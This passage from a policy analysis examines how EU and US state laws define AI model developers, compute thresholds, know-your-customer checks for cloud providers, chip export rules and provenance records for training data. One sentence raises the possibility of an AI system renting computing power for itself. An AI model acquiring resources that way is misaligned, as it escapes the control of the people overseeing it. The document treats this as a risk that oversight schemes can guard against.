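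The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these terms. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

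Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that when several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator but may be the group itself. This gives a regulator an organisation to approach first, but it may also encourage partners to choose a coordinator with little money, since the guidance is based on the coordinator's role and not on its ability to pay.

### The one-third test for modified models

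Companies often build on models that others have trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations.

The test applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider, or by someone working on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. This rule is sensible for contractors because the original provider remains responsible for the model however much of the later training it contracts out.

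If a company that modifies a model neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other models. In the example, a company that added 5 × 10^24 operations would be a provider only if it had no figure for the original, because the threshold would then fall to about 3.3 × 10^24. Not knowing the figure therefore cannot help a company that modifies a model above 10^25 operations, so the company has a reason to ask for it. Not knowing could help only in unusual cases, such as when the Commission had itself designated a smaller model as a systemic risk.

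A new provider's duties are mostly limited to documenting what it changed. But if it passed the threshold by modifying a model with systemic risk, it must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both the original and the new provider may have duties.

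California's fixed threshold can give the opposite answer to the EU's proportional one. The table uses invented amounts of computing power, in operations.

| Original training | Added by the modifier | A third of the original | Is the modifier an EU provider? | Is the modifier a frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties | No; the total is only 2.8 × 10^25 |
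| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | No | Uncertain; the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the modifier used less than a fifth of it |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | No | Yes; the modifier used more than 10^26 itself |

The middle row shows how a model could cross California's threshold without anyone clearly becoming its developer. The original company stopped at 9 × 10^25, so it never trained a frontier model. The modifier ended up with one, but it "used" enough computing power only if the original company's share counts as its own. The Act includes the original run in the model's total, but defines a developer by the computing power that person used. A court trying to carry out the law's purpose would probably count the whole amount, because otherwise two companies could split the training of a very powerful model and neither would have to report an accident with it.

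In the last row, the European test lets a company make a very large change without becoming a provider, because the original model was larger still. California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have avoided this with a fixed threshold. Using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created another covered model, however large the original was. A fixed threshold is also easier to apply, since the modifier need not know how much computation the original took. But there is also a reason to use a proportional test, because the same amount of training probably changes a small model more than a huge one.

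### Five arrangements compared

The next table asks who would count as the developer, or in Europe the provider, in five arrangements:

1. The drug company pays the AI firm to train a model and releases it under its own name.
2. Two companies each own half of a joint venture, which trains and releases a model.
3. A private university in the state trains a model for the drug company, which releases it.
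4. A rich company's wholly owned subsidiary, with little revenue of its own, trains and releases a model.
5. A firm trains a model on its own initiative and sells all its rights to an unrelated buyer, which then releases the model.

In every case the model is general-purpose, takes more than 10^26 operations to train and is available in all four places.

| Arrangement | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
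|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned training | The AI firm; uncertain for the drug company | The AI firm; uncertain for the drug company | The AI firm, and probably the drug company | The drug company |
| Joint venture | The venture; uncertain whether its owners' revenues count | The venture; uncertain whether its owners' revenues count | The venture; uncertain whether its owners' revenues count | The venture |
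| University training for a company | The university; uncertain for the drug company | Uncertain for both, so possibly nobody | The university, and probably the drug company | The drug company |
| Subsidiary with little revenue | The subsidiary, as a large developer | The subsidiary, as a large developer | The subsidiary, as a large developer | The subsidiary, whatever its size |
| Sale before release | The seller; probably not the buyer | The seller; probably not the buyer | The seller; probably not the buyer | Uncertain: the seller or the buyer |

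The joint venture is a difficult case in the three states because their laws do not define "control". If neither owner can outvote the other, each could deny controlling the venture. A venture in its first year might then count as small because it had no revenue in the previous year, even if both owners were very large.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that California has no exemption for academic institutions. The state's revenue test counts money from any source, so a university with a large hospital could exceed $500 million in revenue from patients' bills alone and become a "large frontier developer" after one contract. Public universities may not be covered in Illinois or New York, because both states define a person in terms that seem to leave out government bodies.

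The gap in the three states' laws is clearest when a developer sells a model before releasing it. Making a frontier model available to an outsider for use counts as deploying it, so the seller would probably have to publish a report when it handed over the model. That report would have to describe the model's intended uses, which the buyer may know much better than the seller. If the buyer later released the model to millions of people, it would not have to publish anything, because it had not trained any model. New York and Illinois might still be able to penalise the buyer. Their disclosure rules carry a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing, but neither law defines "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have to file.

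In the EU, selling a model could itself count as placing it on the market, which would make the seller the provider. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that an upstream developer remains responsible when another company builds its model into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If the same approach applies to an outright sale, a seller that excluded the EU would pass the provider's duties to a buyer that released the model there.

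The invented chain of ministry, foundation, university, firm and reseller would probably fall outside all four laws, even if its model were large enough, because a model trained only on genetic sequences is not general-purpose. The Commission gives models of weather or physical systems as examples of models excluded because they perform a narrow set of tasks. This exclusion makes sense for a weather model, but a specialised biological model could be more dangerous than a chatbot and still have no developer under any of these laws.

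### Whether to regulate the model or the company

These difficulties bear on a wider dispute about what should make a developer subject to regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), the policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed using features of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, instead of the computing power used to train a particular model. They argued that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, partly because developers can improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer. Many risks also depend on how the whole company behaves, including how well it protects its models and how it uses unreleased ones.

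Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and that a compute threshold works well as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities but considers it the most suitable measure at present. A threshold based on company size could miss a small team that trained a dangerous model with someone else's money.

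Compute thresholds also cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Whether that is a fault depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to watch the most advanced companies needs a rising threshold, but a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when more advanced models appear.

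The three states combine the two approaches by using computing power to identify developers and revenue to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. Revenue is a poor measure of danger or resources. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell would count as small. A threshold based on research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would cover that laboratory.

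A spending test would also deal better with commissioned training, because the cost appears in the client's accounts whoever runs the computers. It would have to count money paid to outside organizations as well as money spent in-house, which research statistics record separately. It would not help with a client that spent heavily on one dangerous project and very little on other AI work. A company-based rule works best within a corporate group, because the affiliate test counts the group's companies together, and worst when independent companies are linked only by a contract.

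For a project split between independent companies, a model-based rule is the better way to decide whether the law applies, because the total computing power is the same whether one firm does the training or five do. This works only if the law adds the firms' contributions together. The American definitions leave unclear whether contributions are combined, and the European rules compare a modifier's computing power with a third of the original model's, not with the combined total. A compute threshold also cannot determine which of the five firms should be held accountable, or whether their client should be.

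European law treats a sponsor that "has" a model developed as its provider if the sponsor releases the model. American legislatures could borrow that wording and drop the release requirement, so that sponsors are covered from the start of training. They should also include the firm that trains the model, because it knows most about what the model can do. Europe's rule can leave that firm with no duties as a provider, even though the sponsor may be unable to answer technical questions without its help.

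California has a regular opportunity to make such a change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but under the final Act only the Legislature can. That makes the definitions slower to correct, but it is reasonable for elected legislators to decide who must obey the law.

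## Finding out who is behind a purchase of computing power

A legal definition of a developer is of little use unless a regulator can find out that somebody is training a large model, and for whom. A sponsor can keep its contracts private and its name off the model, but the training still has to run on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government use this dependence on chips to oversee AI development. They estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Most AI companies cannot practically run data centres large enough for such training, so they rent from cloud companies, mostly American ones. Computing power is therefore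 easier to oversee than data or software, which anyone can copy, because an overseer has fairly few sellers to question.

### Owners, renters and users

An overseer needs to know who owns the chips, who rents them, and whose work runs on them. In the invented chain, data-centre companies own the chips and rent them to the reseller, which rents them out to the firm. The work running on them is the university's study, which the ministry pays for.

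Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, is an example of the difficulty. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 over suspected chip diversion and inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither department has announced a finding against it.

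Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* relays a Financial Times report that subsidiaries of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lent Megaspeed money in 2024 and that Alibaba is its largest customer. If both accounts are right, a Chinese company is the main user of the chips without owning a share in the company that bought them. A list of current shareholders also doesn't show how a company began. Shilov writes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company with state investors, set up an offshore unit in Singapore.

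Checking a customer's name is not enough either. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. Whether or not it did, a seller needs to check the whole corporate group.

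### How a know-your-customer scheme would work

A know-your-customer rule obliges a seller to establish who its customer is and who stands behind it. Egan and Heim wanted one for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues developed the idea further, arguing that these companies should keep records, verify what customers are doing and in some cases enforce the rules. A scheme along these lines would have five steps:

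1. **Identity.** The provider checks that the customer is a genuine legal entity and that the person opening the account may act for it.
2. **Beneficial owner.** The provider finds out who ultimately owns or controls the customer, looking through any holding companies.
3. **Usage threshold.** The provider works out how much computation the customer has used and compares it with a limit set by the government.
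4. **Report.** The provider tells the Commerce Department about customers that pass the limit or fit an official description of high risk.
5. **Follow-up.** The department asks what the work is for, and can order the provider to restrict or close the account.

Measuring usage is fairly easy because providers already bill by the chip-hour. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. A customer that rents 10,000 of these chips for 116 days uses about 4 × 10^25 operations. The provider can calculate this without looking at the customer's code or data. The figure is an estimate, because the same bill would cover half as much computation if the chips ran at only 20% of their peak.

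Egan and Heim argued that governments can control rented computing power more precisely than chips. Governments cannot recall an exported chip, and its new owner can combine it with others, but a provider can suspend an account at any time. This is a good reason to let questionable customers rent instead of buy, provided that somebody is watching the accounts. The identity check would also help stop an AI system from renting computers for itself, a possibility Egan and Heim raised in a footnote.

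The beneficial owner is often not the sponsor. An honest check on the firm in the invented chain would identify its founders and investors, but not the ministry, the foundation or the university, because none of them owns shares in the firm. The provider should also ask on whose behalf the work will run, and get a signed answer. The firm would name the university, and the Commerce Department could trace the funding from there to the foundation. If the foundation were hiding the ministry, the inquiry might stop there, but the department would know where to ask for payment records. A customer that lied would have signed a false statement, which is easier to prove in court than an intention to deceive.

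The data-centre companies know only the reseller. Unless their contracts require the reseller to carry out the same checks on its customers and hand over the results on request, the scheme would identify only the reseller.

### What happened when banks tried this

Banks have followed such rules for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, counting a customer's cash deposits in a single day as one. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Since 2018, banks have also had to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, along with one person who controls it. A company with five equal owners, each holding 20%, would therefore have to name only the person who controls it.

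Some of the worst failures occurred when one bank relied on another to identify customers. Danske Bank of Denmark pleaded guilty in 2022 to deceiving American banks about the customers of its Estonian branch and its controls on money laundering. The American banks processed the payments but depended on Danske to know whose money it was. A data centre that rents computing power to resellers depends on them in much the same way to know who is using it.

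In other cases the bank had a monitoring system but didn't use it properly. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, and the US Justice Department said the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. A government that required cloud companies to keep records would also have to inspect some of them.

Banks may also report too much. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, partly because a bank can be punished for missing a case but seldom for reporting one needlessly. Investigators cannot read that many reports carefully. Reports on purchases of computing power should be easier to manage, since very few customers train models with 10^26 operations, but their number would grow quickly if the government lowered the reporting threshold.

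A reliable public register would help banks and cloud companies find out who owns their customers. Congress created a national register of beneficial owners in 2021, but it is closed to the general public, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. An American cloud provider still depends largely on what an American customer tells it about who owns the company.

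### Adding up the records

The bank rule on same-day deposits works because one bank sees all the deposits. A sponsor of AI research can hire several performers that use different cloud companies, perhaps for ordinary reasons such as price or available capacity. If the government wants to know about anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations, each cloud company may see only part of the sponsor's total.

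| Provider | Its customer | Operations used | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A drug-discovery start-up | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| B | A university's spin-off company | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| C | A software contractor | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| All three together | One sponsor behind all three customers | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Each provider has followed the rules and has nothing to report. Only someone who has all three records and knows that the customers share a sponsor can see that the total exceeds the limit.

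Providers would therefore have to report usage well below the level that concerns the government. If they reported every customer above 10^25 operations, a sponsor could keep work totalling 10^26 out of the reports only by dividing it among at least ten customers. That is possible, but it requires more contracts and more people who might talk. A limit of 4 × 10^25 would be much weaker, since three customers would be enough. The government would also need to count usage over a long period, such as a year, because training can be paused and resumed.

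The records must identify each party consistently. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators introduced a 20-character code for companies that trade in financial markets, because names alone were a poor way to total what one group owed to many banks. A similar code on cloud accounts would help link subsidiaries of the same group. But the three customers in the table might have no common owner, so the code would connect them only if each had also declared its sponsor.

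Combining the records can also mislead. If the three customers trained separate models, a combined total above a per-model limit does not show that any one model passed it. A large investment fund might also own part of all three customers without having asked for any of the work. The combined total should lead to questions for the sponsor, but it would be unfair to close anybody's account on that evidence alone.

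A government office should add up each customer's purchases across cloud companies, because the companies are competitors and would otherwise have to tell one another about their largest customers. Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on how providers could share information about risks without breaking competition law. They wanted the government's own capacity to be housed in the Commerce Department, which already administers export controls.

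### The American rule on remote access

The United States has moved toward identifying buyers of computing power mainly to limit China's access to chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on.

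Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (January 2026) explained that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud services as exports. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell cited press accounts of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

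BIS changed course with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power "to or for" companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, and it applies if a customer in, say, Germany trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it.

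Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that knowledge in these rules also includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable. A supplier therefore gains nothing by not asking. This is better than trying to prove wilful ignorance years later, but an honest data centre may lose its supply of chips because one customer refuses to answer.

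The duty continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the owner or operator of chips already installed abroad needs permission before it starts providing the restricted access. Data centres already providing it have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low. It is low for large language models, since 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. But the same chips could complete 10^24 operations in about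 39 days. That is the level at which American investment rules prohibit deals over Chinese models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a low threshold makes more sense for the kind of model in the invented chain.

A supplier can check a limit on capacity before any training starts. Such a limit also partly solves the problem of adding up records, because BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and work as one. BIS does not seem to combine access at unconnected data centres, so the three providers in the table might still look separate. The law firms' summaries differ on whether the limit applies to each restricted company or to all of them combined. Katten advises data centres to track usage for each group of related customers, whereas WilmerHale describes a total for the companies that the rule covers.

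The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. It had also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. WilmerHale considers the agency's authority for parts of the rule unclear. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

Even if the rule survives, it identifies only sponsors in certain countries. It requires nothing of an American or British sponsor, however dangerous the research. Because the rule controls exports, it apparently does not cover a data centre inside the United States that rents computing power to a Chinese company. The 2024 proposal would have required a check on that customer.

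### Ownership of half or more

Another BIS rule concerns companies whose owners are on its restricted lists. Traditionally, a restriction on a parent company did not apply to a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity and not itself listed. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025, would extend the restriction to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the stakes are added together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% would be enough.

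The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns 60% of one firm, and that firm owns 50% of another, the rule covers both firms, although the listed company's share of the second firm's profits is only 30%. This makes it harder to escape the restriction by adding a holding company.

BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade agreement with China. In exchange, Beijing agreed to suspend its own restrictions on exports of rare-earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the text is unchanged and will apply again after that date unless BIS acts. Exporters cannot easily rely on a rule about company ownership that has become subject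 to trade negotiations.

The Affiliates Rule is based on ownership, not control. A listed company that appointed most of another firm's directors but owned only 40% of it would not trigger the rule. Nor would one that was only the firm's lender and largest customer, the relationship the Financial Times reported between Alibaba and Megaspeed. The 50% threshold is easy to apply, but research sponsors usually exert influence through contracts rather than ownership. The remote access rule is more useful here because it covers work done "for" somebody.

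### Bills in Congress

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would settle the doubt about BIS's authority. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, including by negligence, which seems to cover chips in American data centres as well as foreign ones. The Commerce Department could require a licence for such access where it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

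Other proposals concern the sale of chips. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that members of both parties want to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill. As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries, but the House's version had nothing comparable. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would require the department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Unlike the other rules, this would make officials answer for their decisions to allow sales.

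The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to confirm their location. One method times a chip's response to a trusted server and uses the speed of light to calculate the greatest possible distance between them. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, so it is not in mainland China. A slow response doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because an ordinary network delay could also cause it. The method also doesn't identify who is using the chip, and someone in another country may be renting it.

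### A smuggling case in Texas

Prosecutions for chip smuggling show some of what investigators can find out when the paperwork is false. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's summary of the court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping documents to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

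Investigators traced more than $50 million in funding for the scheme to China. As with MKULTRA, payment records were useful even though other records could not be trusted. But a payment record shows only who sent the money, and the sender may be another intermediary. The case is good evidence that ownership checks at the point of sale can fail, but much weaker evidence about who eventually used the chips.

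Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that the Trump administration has charged 17 defendants across six such investigations. Prosecution probably deters some smugglers, but it usually starts after at least some of the chips have been shipped, and a conviction does not recover them.

### Registries, workloads and inspections

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, and require owners to report every sale. The November rule creates a limited version. Suppliers may ship chips to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if they send BIS monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. The reports do not track individual chips after shipment.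 Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could compare the two to look for chips that have left a data centre, since those chips would no longer use its electricity.

A registry can help with ownership but doesn't show what the computing power is used for. Heim and colleagues examined workload classification, in which a provider uses information it already has to work out what kind of job a customer is running. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with constant traffic between them, while a service that answers the public's questions uses more power at some times of day than others. Providers could often tell these apart without reading the customer's data.

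Training a model has become harder to distinguish from using one, because developers now train models partly by having them generate and check huge numbers of answers, which resembles ordinary use. Classifying a computing job also does not reveal its subject, since a model of proteins and a model of English may produce similar traffic. Classification can therefore help officials decide whom to question, but they have to learn the subject from the customer.

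Countries that agreed to limit large training runs would face the same problem, but they could not order each other's companies to answer questions. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would check whether the record accounted for the snapshots from a sample of chips. Inspectors could then learn how a model was trained without watching the training. They would need to know where nearly all the important chips were, since they could not inspect a chip they didn't know about.

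*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent verification methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Using several methods is sensible because each has different weaknesses. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested. A treaty signed now would have to depend more on human inspectors and informants than on the chips. It would still have an advantage over the biological weapons treaty, because a data centre with tens of thousands of chips uses so much electricity that it is hard to disguise.

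### Privacy, foreign providers and smaller models

A government file that combined providers' records of how much computing power each customer uses would show how much every large AI company was spending on training and perhaps when its next model was due. Rivals and foreign spies would want to see it, and an administration in dispute with a company could misuse it. Egan and Heim argued that their approach needs no sacrifice of privacy, because providers already know how much each customer uses. This is true of one provider's records, but the combined file would be new. It should hold only totals, owners and declared sponsors for the largest customers, and the office that keeps it should log every search. Officials could then ask for more about a particular customer if they had a reason.

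Foreign providers are a more serious problem for a purely American scheme, since a customer that did not want to answer questions could rent from them instead. The November rule reduces this problem by regulating foreign data centres through the American chips they need. That works as long as the alternatives to those chips are worse. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a complete ban on cloud access would cost American companies business and encourage China to rely on its own chips, and strict licensing could have the same effect more slowly. They preferred working towards common standards with other governments, which could also question sponsors that American officials cannot reach.

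A scheme for cloud companies also misses developers that own their data centres, since they are their own providers. Egan and Heim suggested that these developers might keep the same records about their internal use of computing power. An outside body would need to check the records, because only the developer would have a copy.

Distributed training divides one training run among computers in different places, so that no data centre holds many of the chips. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. The method has since improved, so this figure is not an upper limit today. But someone has to rent the machines, so combining records by sponsor would reveal a distributed run more easily than satellite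 photographs or building inspections would.

Falling compute needs are harder to deal with. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen. If it halves every eight months, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years and 1.6 × 10^24 in four. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly for this reason. But each time the threshold was lowered, the checks would cover more customers with harmless projects, and eventually the checks would cost more than they were worth.

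Tracking compute is most useful for the largest new models, which need a great many chips at once. A specialised biological model may never need that many, and running a copy of a finished model takes little computing power. An investigator trying to find out who commissioned either of those would do better to start with the data or the model itself.

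## Tracing data and models back to those who commissioned them

An investigator who finds a copy of a dangerous model, but no bills for computing power, has to work backwards from the model itself. Provenance is the documented origin and chain of custody of data or of a model. Responsibility for a model depends on decisions as well as possession, so its provenance record must show who has held the model and who requested, paid for, built, checked and received each piece of work.

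### A custody record for one model

Suppose the model in the invented chain ends up helping a vaccine laboratory. Its custody record might look like this.

| Stage | Who asked | Who paid | Who built | Who checked | Who received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled virus sequences | University | Ministry, through the foundation and the university | A labelling company | The university's biologists | The AI firm |
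| Trained model | University | Ministry, by the same route | The AI firm, on the reseller's chips | The university's safety committee | The AI firm keeps the model; the university gets the results |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Ministry | Ministry, directly | An outside testing firm | A technical official at the ministry | Ministry and university |
| Deployment | Vaccine laboratory | Ministry | The AI firm, which hosts the model | The same official | Five named scientists |

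The second column matters most for finding the sponsor, and ordinary technical records usually lack it. The payment column should name the original source of the money as well as the last payer. Each entry also needs a date and a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. With the hash, an investigator can check that the model the testers examined is the one the scientists are using.

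The giver and the receiver should both sign the record of each transfer, so that neither can falsify it alone. But if a foundation acted as nominal sponsor to hide a ministry's role, everyone below it in the chain would sign, in good faith, records that named the wrong sponsor.

### What FrontierMath's contributors knew

Contributors to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath lacked some of these entries, although the work was lawful and harmless. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, introduced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's support became public only on 20 December, when the company announced its o3 model and Epoch acknowledged the support in a new version of its paper.

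*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email. The post suggested that most of them thought only Epoch would have the questions and answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, still unfinished at the time, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

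Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in reply to the post, saying that the mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not systematically, and it had not named the company. He wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source". Epoch AI later said that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if Epoch was allowed to mention an AI company but not to name OpenAI. In that case, the contract explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI to contributors, but not why it did not tell many of them that an AI company was paying.

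Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that a company can benefit without training on the problems, by scoring many experimental models on them and developing the designs that do best. OpenAI has said that it did not use the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The economist Paul Romer also objected to the set of 50. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance, which the arrangement did not provide.

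None of this shows that OpenAI's score was false. The harm was to contributors who might have refused to take part. Some commenters thought that people had joined to help warn the public about dangerous progress in AI, and would not have wanted to give one developer a private tool for speeding it up. That complaint is fair even if the benchmark did more good than harm, because the choice to take part belonged to the contributors.

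Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part. The benchmark's current page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to a subset. It also reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A custody record therefore has to identify the dataset version, because scores from before the update don't apply to the corrected problems.

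### What data suppliers can tell

Many people who prepare training data know less than the mathematicians did. Josh Dzieza's *Inside the AI Factory* (2023) reported that labelling projects often had meaningless code names and that annotators did not know whom they were working for. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had used crowd workers, hired through Figure Eight, to label images for Project Maven. Workers outlining cars in a photograph are unlikely to guess that the customer is an army.

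The labelling company knows more, because it writes or receives the instructions and signs the contract. A firm that builds training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises and is scored on, knows even more about the skill involved. If it designs a network for a model to break into, it knows that the client wants a model that can hack. It may not know whether the client plans to sell that ability, measure it or train the model to refuse such requests.

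Clients have a good reason to say little, because a rival could infer their plans from the data they order. A supplier could still tell its workers the general purpose, such as military use or a test for dangerous abilities, without naming the client. The supplier should know the client's name and purpose before it starts work on virus data.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must list large public datasets and the website domains from which they took the most content, and say whether they used data from their own users. They must also name any AI models on the market that generated training data for them. They need only give a general description of private datasets that are not publicly known.

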